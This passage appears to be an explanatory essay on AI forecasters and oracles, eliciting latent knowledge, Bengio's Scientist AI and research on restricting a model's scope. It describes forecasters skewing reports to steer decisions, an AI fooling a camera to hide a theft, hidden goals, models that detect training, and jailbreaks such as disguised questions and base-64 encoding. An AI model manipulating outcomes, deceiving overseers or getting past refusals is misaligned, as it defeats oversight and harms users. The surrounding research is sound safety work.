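A forecast usually changes events by changing what people do. Designers can therefore ask the AI what will happen under each action people might take. In a simplified Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Many infections always occur without distancing and never occur with it. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads officials to prevent the infections and a low one lets them happen. But two separate forecasts can both be right, one that the infections are certain without distancing and another that they will not happen with it.

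This works only if the forecasts affect the outcome entirely through the listed actions. If the public also stays at home after reading the forecasts, they again influence what they predict. The descriptions of the actions must also be detailed. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant. A forecast that he will not enjoy one of them could still lead him to order a cheap dish there.

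Separate forecasts also create a new reason to lie, because people use them to choose between actions. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20% chance and correctly gives the other 25%, the decision-maker takes the worse action, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. She never tries the better action, so nobody discovers the lie.

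Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and score each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the world more predictable, because that helps its rivals just as much. Suppose two forecasters both claim that the better action has a 20% chance of success. If one switches to the honest figure of 50%, the decision-maker, who uses the more optimistic forecast for each action, now takes the better action. The honest forecaster's loss is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, so the honest forecaster does better by 0.09.

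Hudson proved that under zero-sum scoring rules, the decision-maker always chooses the best action when no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. He also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Designers would have to introduce such a rule deliberately, since ordinary accuracy scores are not zero-sum.

His proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information, and they establish only a weak incentive for honesty about actions that nobody takes. In his experiments, which had eight actions and eight outcomes, he trained small neural networks through the effect of their forecasts on a simulated decision-maker. With an ordinary accuracy score, the networks became better at predicting whichever action she chose but much worse at predicting the others, and her results soon stopped improving. With the zero-sum score,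 both accuracy and her results kept improving. Training on two different forecasts from the same network also reduced manipulation that the network had already learned, and it worked better than just removing the reward for manipulation. These results support the theory, but they come from a setting far simpler than a language model advising a government.

### Optimizing a score or learning to predict

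The forecaster that announced a certain bank run did so by comparing the losses that would follow each possible report. A system can also learn to make accurate forecasts without this comparison. Suppose it starts with a forecast of 40%, sees that runs follow about 50% of the time, and changes its forecast to 50%. It then sees runs 55% of the time, changes its forecast again, and gradually settles at 60%. Each change brings the forecast closer to the frequency of runs it has observed, but the system never accounts for how a different forecast would have changed events.

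Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Those forecasts aren't necessarily good for the bank. In the version with three self-consistent forecasts, a system that starts at 40% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. The starting point determines which forecast the system reaches, and the system is not steering toward either one.

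The same distinction applies to Karnofsky's tool. The tool may be harmless even if its `predict` function takes the program's own report into account, but it becomes manipulative when it also chooses the report based on how that report will affect the score.

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have already written. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that these predictions never change the text, so training does not reward models for using their influence. But it doesn't teach them to ignore their influence either, because the data contain no cases in which a prediction could have changed the text. How a model behaves once its predictions can affect what happens depends on how it generalizes. It could learn to imitate the many people in the data who reason about the effects of their own predictions.

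According to the paper, a model would ideally never take its own influence into account, a property called consequence-blindness. This property is hard to define because a forecast can affect events through its readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, or by changing which questions people ask next. It is also unclear whether ordinary training would favor a model that ignores all of these effects.

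Hudson lists several ways a system could learn to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it on the effects of its forecasts. For example, it might search possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Competition could have the same effect. If customers compare two forecasting services and keep the one with the better accuracy record, they will keep one that always announces a bank run over a self-consistent one, because its average loss is 0.20 rather than 0.24, even though it causes more runs.

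Later stages of training can introduce consequences directly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train language models on real outcomes, rewarding forecasts with a low quadratic loss. This improved the models' scores by 5–10%. But with enough training, the models may drift toward forecasts near 0 or 100%. Such forecasts resemble announcing that a bank run is certain, but they are not good evidence of manipulation, since a model can become overconfident without affecting any event.

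The danger would be greater if people read the forecasts before the events and developers then used the results as rewards. In the bank example, reinforcement learning would try different reports and reinforce 100% because it scores better than 60%, even if the model never reasoned about why. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by never using the effects of a deployed prediction as a training signal.

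No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested directly whether language models skew their forecasts to make them come true. A related study, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), had five leading models predict how various ideas, including some of their own, would change the results of machine-learning experiments. The models were at most 0.03 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas. This is mildly reassuring about bias, but the predictions could not influence the results, so skewing them could not have made them come true.

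Researchers could test this directly by telling a model how readers would react to each possible forecast and checking whether it reports 60% or 100%. They would need to repeat the test after training the model on forecasts that people had acted on, because a model that reported 60% before this training might not do so afterward.

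## True answers and answers that only look true

Developers can score a forecast of a bank run because they eventually find out whether it happened. For other questions, people may never learn the right answer. If an oracle designs a security system too complicated for any engineer to follow, the owners may be unable to tell whether it works or only appears to. Training an oracle to tell the truth about such questions requires comparing each answer with something, and often the only thing available is what people believe.

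### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI controls the machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. One sequence might trap a robber. Another might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while the robber leaves with the real one. Both videos show a diamond, and the sequences of actions can be too complicated for people to follow.

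To predict the second video correctly, the model has to account for the picture, so its calculations probably include the fact that the diamond is gone. Information that a model uses but does not output is called latent knowledge. The owners could install more cameras, but the AI might find plans that fool those too. Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to ask the model whether the diamond is still in the room and get an honest answer.

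The simplest approach is to add a reporter, an extra neural network component that reads the model's internal calculations and answers questions. Developers would train it on easy cases, where people know what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones. This could produce a direct translator, which finds what represents the diamond in the model's calculations and reports where the diamond is. It could also produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

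| Case | Where the diamond is | What a judge believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | In the room | In the room | "In the room" | "In the room" |
| Obvious theft | Gone | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft behind a picture | Gone | In the room | "Gone" | "In the room" |

The developers can correctly label only the first two cases, and the two reporters get the same score on those. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If judges mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the translator loses points on those 10, while the simulator predicts the mistakes and loses none.

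A developer who tries to train a system to tell the truth may actually be training it to say what a person would believe. Such a system might be fairly safe, as Cohen and Hutter argued about imitation, but it can't warn people about anything they would have missed themselves.

None of this shows that training would produce the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues considered it unclear which reporter would emerge. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method once they could describe a plausible way for it to fail.

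### Better labels and simpler reporters

One fix is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the judges, and then label the cases herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that people could discover, and she exploits flaw 9. The judges think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the judges now gets the case wrong, even though the translator gets it right.

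But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a tireless person who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would find flaw 9 and score as well as the translator. It would fail only when the AI exploits something nobody understands, such as a fact about transistors that lets a harmless-looking sequence corrupt the camera's memory. The operator can't create a training example of this, because she doesn't understand it either. AI assistants could teach her more science, but teaching people what the model has learned might take far more computing power than training the model did.

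Another repair is to penalize complexity, so that training picks the simpler of two reporters with equal scores. The simulator has to model how people reason about the whole scene, whereas the translator only has to find the diamond. If that makes the translator simpler, the penalty favors it.

But the translator becomes more complex the more the model's way of representing the world differs from people's, while the simulator's complexity depends only on how people think. If the model represents the room as atoms or fields, the translator needs rules for recognizing a diamond among them. Its complexity might then rise to 2,000, and the penalty would favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computing time was more promising, because the translator can reuse computation the model has already done, but they did not find a version they could show would work.

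They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward understanding why the problem is hard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page by the research group EleutherAI, notes that the most common approach is still some version of asking a model what it thinks. GreaterWrong's index of forum posts, *eliciting latent knowledge*, includes a May 2025 post about obstacles in the research program of Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center. Others have tried to build the difference between truth and belief into an oracle's training data.

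### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an oracle called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. Yoshua Bengio then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it, and announced the launch on 3 June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

In the proposal, a world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to calculate how likely a statement is to be true. The system keeps competing theories and gives more weight to those that explain the data better.

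For example, a patient on a blood thinner wants to know whether drug A is safe for her. The system considers two theories: that the drugs don't interact and 2% of such patients bleed, or that they do interact and 20% bleed. It gives the theories equal weight, then reads a leaflet in which the manufacturer calls the combination safe. Suppose manufacturers write this about 95% of safe combinations and 60% of unsafe ones. The weights are now 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for no interaction and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for an interaction. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 61% and 39%.

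The estimated risk of bleeding is then 0.61 × 2% + 0.39 × 20%, or about 9%. A system that kept only the more likely theory would report 2%. If hospitals report interactions for 90% of unsafe combinations and 10% of safe ones, a report from one hospital would lower the probability of the safe theory to 15% and raise the estimated risk to about 17%.

The system treats the leaflet as evidence but does not assume its claims are true. Bengio and colleagues express much of the proposal mathematically in a later paper, where they propose converting nearly all human writing into records of who said what, which they call contextualization. The record "the manufacturer stated that the combination is safe" is true even if the combination is deadly. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go into the data as facts.

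Whenever a record contains a claim, the system must also estimate the probability that the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Before anyone reads the leaflet, the chance that it will call the combination safe is 47.5% + 30% = 77.5%, but the chance that the combination is safe is 50%. A human simulator would confuse these two questions, while Scientist AI lets users ask each one separately.

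A component called the Predictor calculates the probabilities. Another, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements relevant to a question, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The system can show these statements to the user, which partly fills in the "report" step that Karnofsky left unexplained.

### Whether "true" comes to mean true

Labeling a statement as a fact doesn't guarantee that the system will treat it as one. The system might come to interpret "the diamond is in the room" as "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is in the room", and in almost every record people have written, these statements are either both true or both false.

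Bengio and colleagues expect the model to learn the ordinary meaning of statements because it explains more of the data with fewer assumptions. A single fact about a drug can account for leaflets, hospital reports and blood tests in several languages, whereas a hidden second meaning would make the model more complicated without making it fit the data better. This argument resembles the penalty on complexity, and it may have the same weakness if the Predictor's internal calculations are very unlike human concepts. But Scientist AI may have less to translate than the SmartVault, because some of its reasoning is in ordinary statements from the start.

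The paper treats these expectations as assumptions for researchers to test, for example by checking whether the system gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of a question. It also acknowledges that the network could contain knowledge that never appears in the Explainer's statements, so the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Reasons to expect no goals

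According to an abstract on LawZero's research page, agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act, each of which comes in degrees. Scientist AI should have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

Goals could enter through human writing, since a model that learns to continue people's sentences may also learn to imitate their wish to survive. Contextualization is supposed to prevent this by treating such sentences as evidence about their authors. Goals could also enter through rewards, so training never uses the effects of the Predictor's answers. Developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions by comparing how well they did after release.

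Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance and illustrate it with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes the actual chance of that step, so every forecast in that range is correct. A forecaster who wanted the number to reach +5 could therefore forecast 75% whenever the number was below +5 and 25% whenever it was above.

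A consequence-invariant forecaster can't steer toward +5. It must treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways, so if it forecasts 75% at −3, it must forecast 25% at +3, and steering toward +5 would require 75% at both. It can still steer toward zero, because that plan is its own mirror image, so consequence-invariance rules out only some goals. The paper also requires consequence-invariance only of the training process, because a Predictor that is still learning will make lopsided mistakes.

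The other reason is that training has a single best result. The data and the system's starting assumptions determine an ideal probability for every statement, and a Predictor that matched all these probabilities could not choose answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that more computing power should make Scientist AI safer as well as more accurate, because it would bring the Predictor closer to this ideal.

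The 2025 proposal also suggested asking about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle does. The later version instead has the Predictor estimate what would happen after each answer it might give. If several answers would come true, a separate program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, the program could choose 10% because that forecast makes a run least likely. This makes the choice visible, but it also means the system as a whole selects some answers by their effects.

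### The safety theorem

A Predictor only approaches the ideal, so it might become dangerous before it gets there. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if using it, with safeguards in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed limit compared with giving no answers. They group all possible Predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. They proved that

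chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if no group contains more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The bound holds because the dangerous fraction in every group is at most C × R, and the average over all groups can't be higher than that.

The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the values of C and R, and nobody can calculate either directly. To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake has a 1% chance and the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

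But a neural network's mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has learned that encouraging a user to avoid friends does no harm. That one error might lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, and R would then be at least one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also accept that dangerous Predictors might be much more common if the harmful errors follow patterns shared by many networks with the same loss.

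A hidden goal could coordinate the mistakes in the same way. Training might by chance produce a goal-seeking process inside the Predictor, even without rewarding it. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to make a long series of coordinated mistakes, which training does not reward. The lack of reward is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system trained by reinforcement learning, but a weaker reason to expect almost none, because a single goal is a compact way to produce many coordinated mistakes.

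LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. This is accurate, but no experiment has shown that a real system meets those conditions. The paper suggests that researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

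The paper also gives a fallback result that does not involve C or R. With enough training, the system becomes as safe as one with ideal answers and the same safeguards. Relying on this result still means assuming that the safeguards would be enough with ideal answers. That is uncertain because those answers are ideal only for the data available. If no record contains evidence of a drug's long-term side effects, an honest Predictor will underestimate them.

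### What LawZero has tested

LawZero's research page describes an experiment on ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off some of the activity, as in a training technique called dropout, or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, all identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing labeled examples, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise.

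The result is mildly encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge, because it shows that models can report some facts about their own workings. But the researchers made the disturbances themselves and knew every correct answer, so these were like the easy cases in the SmartVault. The result is also a reason to worry about hidden goals, because developers have used dropout in training, and a model that detects it might be able to tell when it is in training and behave well only then. The experiment does not test Scientist AI, and the page gives no results from a trained version of it.

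### Checking other systems

LawZero expects people to use Scientist AI partly as a guardrail on agents that other developers build. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The guardrail would estimate the probability that the patch causes harm and block it if the risk was too high. The same check applies to the Predictor's own answers. If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 3% with it, answering roughly triples the odds of harm, and the system would withhold the answer if the maximum allowed increase were smaller than that.

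The estimates will contain errors, because no computer can calculate the ideal probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues reply that people can leave a margin for error. If the estimates are within two percentage points of the ideal and people will accept a 5% risk, the guardrail can block everything with an estimated risk above 3%. Bengio and colleagues add that such errors don't give the Predictor an incentive to steer events.

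That reply is about the Predictor's motives, but an agent may have motives of its own. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that submits 50,000 different harmful plans will get about five approved, even though the Predictor never coordinated its mistakes. The safety theorem does not cover such deliberate attacks. Limiting the number of attempts and investigating any agent whose plans the guardrail often blocks would both help.

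*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves more generally that for any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe, there is an agent it always mislabels. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself and does the opposite of what the program predicts. If the program labels this agent unsafe, the agent behaves safely, so a cautious guardrail that blocked it would lose only some useful work. The proof therefore does not rule out a checker that errs toward blocking.

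Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 500 answers raises the odds of some harm by 1% and the effects multiply, the odds become about 145 times as high. Bengio and colleagues treat a limit on the total risk as a separate requirement and leave open how to divide it among answers.

### True answers that do harm

An honest answer to a question about making a weapon could be far more dangerous than a false one. Karnofsky had this worry about his general tool, and Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument. The guardrail could withhold such an answer, but only if its designers have named the harm and the Predictor predicts it. Bengio and colleagues accept that defining harm well enough to withstand a system trying to exploit the definition might amount to solving the whole problem of AI safety. They think an imperfect definition will do here because training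 never rewards the Predictor for avoiding the harm, and so doesn't push it towards loopholes. This argument doesn't cover people who want the weapon, who have reason to look for loopholes themselves.

The rule also relies on silence being safe. If a patient asks whether her chest pain is an emergency, withholding the answer might kill her, and the paper leaves such cases for separate analysis. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio said the technical work also needs strong governance, since even a safe method could do harm if the wrong people used it.

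### The cost of a second system

Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero started with about $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers. It planned to demonstrate the method on a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading ones.

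Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI need not be less capable than a language model trained with the same data and computing power. Contextualization adds information to the text without removing any. The Predictor could even predict text as a language model does, by estimating the probability of statements such as "the next word is 'safe'". The design can therefore express the same predictions, but it may need more data or computing power to learn them, and the paper reports no test of this.

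Developers would also have to train the full design's Predictor from scratch, rather than start from an existing language model, using data from a contextualization process that nobody has yet specified in detail. Infobae reports that Bengio acknowledged most leading companies are still betting on agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. A guardrail would suit those companies better than a replacement because they could keep their agents, but they would have to pay for a second system about as capable as the agents.

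### How much of the scope it specifies

Scientist AI comes much closer to a specification than Karnofsky's short program did, although each part of its scope still has a gap.

| Part of the scope | What the proposal specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions accepted | Statements of limited length that are either true or false | How to turn an ordinary request into such statements |
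| Form of answer | A probability, sometimes with supporting statements, or no answer | How to make the supporting statements easy to check |
| Data and actions | A fixed set of records; the Predictor itself only answers | How to produce the records, and which tools the surrounding program may use |
| Criterion | Closeness to the ideal probabilities | The exact starting assumptions, the harms to avoid and the limits on risk |

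The largest gap is between what the Predictor can answer and what the person asks. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, but the driver's question about her meeting isn't a statement. A surrounding program would first have to propose driving and emailing the chair as options. The Predictor could then give honest estimates of their chances, 90% and 95%, and something else would have to decide whether the difference is worth asking for a favor.

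## Whether a trained model keeps to the scope it is given

Even if someone filled every gap in that table, the system could still ignore part of its specification. The route planner cannot leave its scope, because its program contains only places, roads and minutes. A company that wants a narrow service today often starts with a general language model, which can already discuss poetry, medicine and law, and tries to make it refuse everything outside one subject. The company can find out whether the model does so only by testing it.

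### Refusing questions from other subjects

The simplest way to limit which questions a model answers is to write the limit in English in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. A company might tell the model to answer only requests about sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is favorable) and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with several kinds of training.

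The researchers used three families of small language models and a public collection of tasks, such as summarizing news articles, finishing stories and working out what a described function returns. In each experiment they chose some kinds of task for the model to accept and others for it to refuse, usually with 2,048 examples of each. They then tested the model on new examples of both, and on kinds of request that were in neither set.

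Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers to permitted requests and on "I cannot answer that" for the rest. Preference training shows the model both kinds of reply to each request and trains it to favor the right one. A probe leaves the model unchanged and trains a small separate network that uses the model's internal activity to determine whether to refuse. Circuit breakers, which other researchers had developed for dangerous requests, train the model so that its internal activity on a forbidden request no longer resembles its activity before the training. The model then tends to respond to forbidden requests with gibberish, such as the same word repeated, while its activity on permitted requests stays roughly the same.

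In one experiment, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had to accept six kinds of language task and refuse mathematics and programming.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Mathematics and programming refused | Unfamiliar requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
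| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

A perfect method would score 0%, 100% and 100%. Every kind of training taught the model to refuse mathematics and programming requests, but it refused unfamiliar requests much less reliably. The fine-tuned model refused 95% of the requests it had practiced refusing and only 28% of the unfamiliar ones, which is worse than the system prompt alone with no training. Results varied a lot from task to task, so small differences in the table mean little, but this one is large. The model seems to have learned to recognize mathematics without learning the limits of the permitted subjects.

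Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data included more kinds of forbidden request, and the researchers think such examples are usually easy to collect. But no collection covers every subject, for the same reason that nobody can list in advance every question people will ask a general system. The probe came closest to rejecting all unfamiliar requests, but it also rejected almost one in five permitted ones.

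Yunis and colleagues also attacked their models. They added a false system prompt, asked a permitted question before the forbidden one, or had another language model keep rewriting the request until the model answered. The probe and the circuit breakers held up better than fine-tuning, but the researchers concluded that "none of these methods are even close to perfect". Requests written in base-64, a way of encoding data as text, seemed to get past every method, although the replies were mostly generic or meaningless. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model processed the end of a prompt, whereas circuit breakers changed its activity throughout, which may be why circuit breakers were harder to get past.

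Larger models follow instructions better, so they might need less training to stay on a subject. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 publicly downloadable models with up to 235 billion parameters. They gave each model 21 roles in turn, such as scheduling medical appointments. Each system prompt listed what the model should and shouldn't answer, with sample refusals and rules for resisting manipulation. On average, the models failed to refuse about 12% of 3,351 factual questions on unrelated subjects.

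Next, a language model rewrote the same questions to seem part of the role. For example, an appointment assistant might refuse to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, but solve it for a patient who says the solutions are the times of her two appointments, in hours after noon, and asks when to come. The average failure rate rose to about 71% on these disguised questions.

The largest model, Qwen-3, accepted 99% of the questions within its role and refused 99% of the plainly off-topic ones, but it refused only 29% of the disguised off-topic ones. Llama 3.3 refused 4% of the disguised questions. A Mistral model did best, refusing 76%, but it also refused 27% of the questions it should have answered, much as the probe did. Prompts that directed a model back to its instructions helped, and raised Llama's results by 41%.

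Lei and colleagues argue that a system which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control in a way that could matter elsewhere. That seems too strong for the disguised questions. Telling a patient that her appointments are at two and three o'clock harms nobody, and a good human receptionist might solve the equation too. The specification also doesn't settle whether the patient's question is about mathematics or about her appointments. The results are better evidence that a limit written in English does not determine which questions a model accepts, even when the model follows it almost perfectly in ordinary use.

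*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a gate that rejects or redirects any question outside the permitted scope. The gate learns from permitted questions alone, so its designers would not have to collect examples of every forbidden subject. The paper acknowledges that the gate could let some off-topic requests through, and that it could wrongly reject questions on some topics, or from some groups of users, more often than others. For example, it might turn away the woman who calls her blood thinner a little pink pill.

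### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training leaves unwanted abilities in the model, and a clever prompt or more training may bring them out again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning them at all. They removed text about biology that could be used in weapons from the training data, and measured the effect with a public test that uses fairly harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

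Their filter first searched each document for keywords. If it found at least two, a small language model trained for the purpose classified the document as one to keep or remove. A stricter version skipped this second step and removed everything the keywords caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

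The researchers first had to fix the test. It was multiple-choice with four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge.

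The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. The researchers fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. By their estimate, this was more than ten times as much tampering as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Circuit breakers were far more fragile and began to fail after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many for a determined attacker, and think that finding good-quality dangerous text to train on may be the larger obstacle.

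But the filtered models answered well when each question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breakers helped prevent this, but no model resisted fine-tuning and supplied text together. Limiting the questions a model can answer therefore depends on limiting the data it can access, because a model that was never trained on a subject can answer questions about it once its designers connect it to a search engine.

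Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to filter training data more precisely, so that a model would know biology but not medicine. A history of the First World War might contain one sentence about treating infected wounds, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep that sentence or discard the whole history. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore labeled individual tokens. In one version, the model could see the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker.

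The researchers trained models of several sizes, up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computation spent on the largest filtered model to predict medical text equally well. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, and their answers to ordinary health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as an unfiltered model's.

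The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because people worry most about the largest models. Filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Earlier work on toxic language gave reason to expect the opposite, since it suggested that a model needs some familiarity with a kind of content to recognize and refuse it.

Filtering partly restores what Vaniver liked about narrow tools, which was that people could be confident a program contained no model of anything irrelevant. But a route planner models only roads, while a model filtered for medicine still covers every other subject. Because filtering works by naming what to leave out, somebody has to think of each danger beforehand and decide where it begins. Blood clotting, for example, is biology, but it is also most of what a doctor needs to understand about blood thinners.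 O'Brien and colleagues set this problem aside and used an existing test to define their target. They note that attempts to draw such boundaries usually leave gray areas that people can exploit.

Filtering may also work badly against the danger that most concerned Yudkowsky. Novels, advertisements, letters and arguments on LessWrong all contain knowledge of how people react to what they read, so it isn't confined to a few passages that a filter could identify. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, and fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. In their tests, filtering toxic text did not consistently make a model more resistant to tampering. Skill at persuasion looks more like a tendency than a fact, although nobody seems to have tested whether filtering could remove it.

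### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on others, though designers usually expect it not to. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure computer code. The models then gave misaligned answers, meaning ones at odds with what their developers and users want, to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views.

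*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews this result and later work on it. The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training had not simply removed their ability to refuse. This makes the problem easy to miss. Yunis and colleagues measured whether a model refused off-topic requests and how well it did its permitted tasks, but a model could pass both tests and still give bad answers to the off-topic questions it failed to refuse.

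Other researchers produced the same effect by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Training on one subject altered a model's answers on many others, even when the researchers trained only a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest changes anyone can make to a model. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change each of them separately. A rank-1 adapter for that table has only 8,000 numbers, one for each row and one for each column, and changes each entry by the product of its row's number and its column's number.

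Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the cause in the training process, the original model and the data. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning to see whether the usual one had missed a solution that learned the task equally well and did less damage elsewhere. They found no strong example, but the training did change the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions. This would be expected if the training altered something the model uses for many subjects.

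The damage was worse on some questions than on others. The researchers could partly predict where it would occur by using the model's activity when it read a question before any narrow training. A developer might use this to choose which subjects to test, but it would not show that the other subjects are safe.

Drexler had expected effective training for a bounded task to direct a system's computation toward that task. These experiments show that this doesn't happen automatically when the system starts as a general model. They don't show that it never can. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues have studied a way to keep the effect narrow, which adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original model gives a harmless answer to some unrelated question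 99% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time. If the fine-tuned model does the same, the divergence is zero. If it gives the harmful answer 20% of the time, one common version of the formula gives

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.01) ≈ 0.43

Training then avoids the penalty only if it leaves the model's other answers unchanged. But the designers still have to choose which questions to apply the penalty to, so they again face the difficulty of covering subjects they have not thought of.

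The models in these experiments were trained on deliberately bad examples, so the results are not evidence that training a model on correct directions would make it hostile. The risk is that a narrow data set contains bad examples nobody has noticed, such as medical advice that was sound 20 years ago. Refusing off-topic questions would hide some of the damage. Suppose a tenth of the model's off-topic answers have become harmful. If it answers 12% of plain off-topic questions, as the average model in *OffTopicEval* did, a user gets a harmful answer to about one such question in 80. If she disguises the questions and it answers 71% of them, she gets a harmful answer to about one in 14.

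### Answers that a program can check

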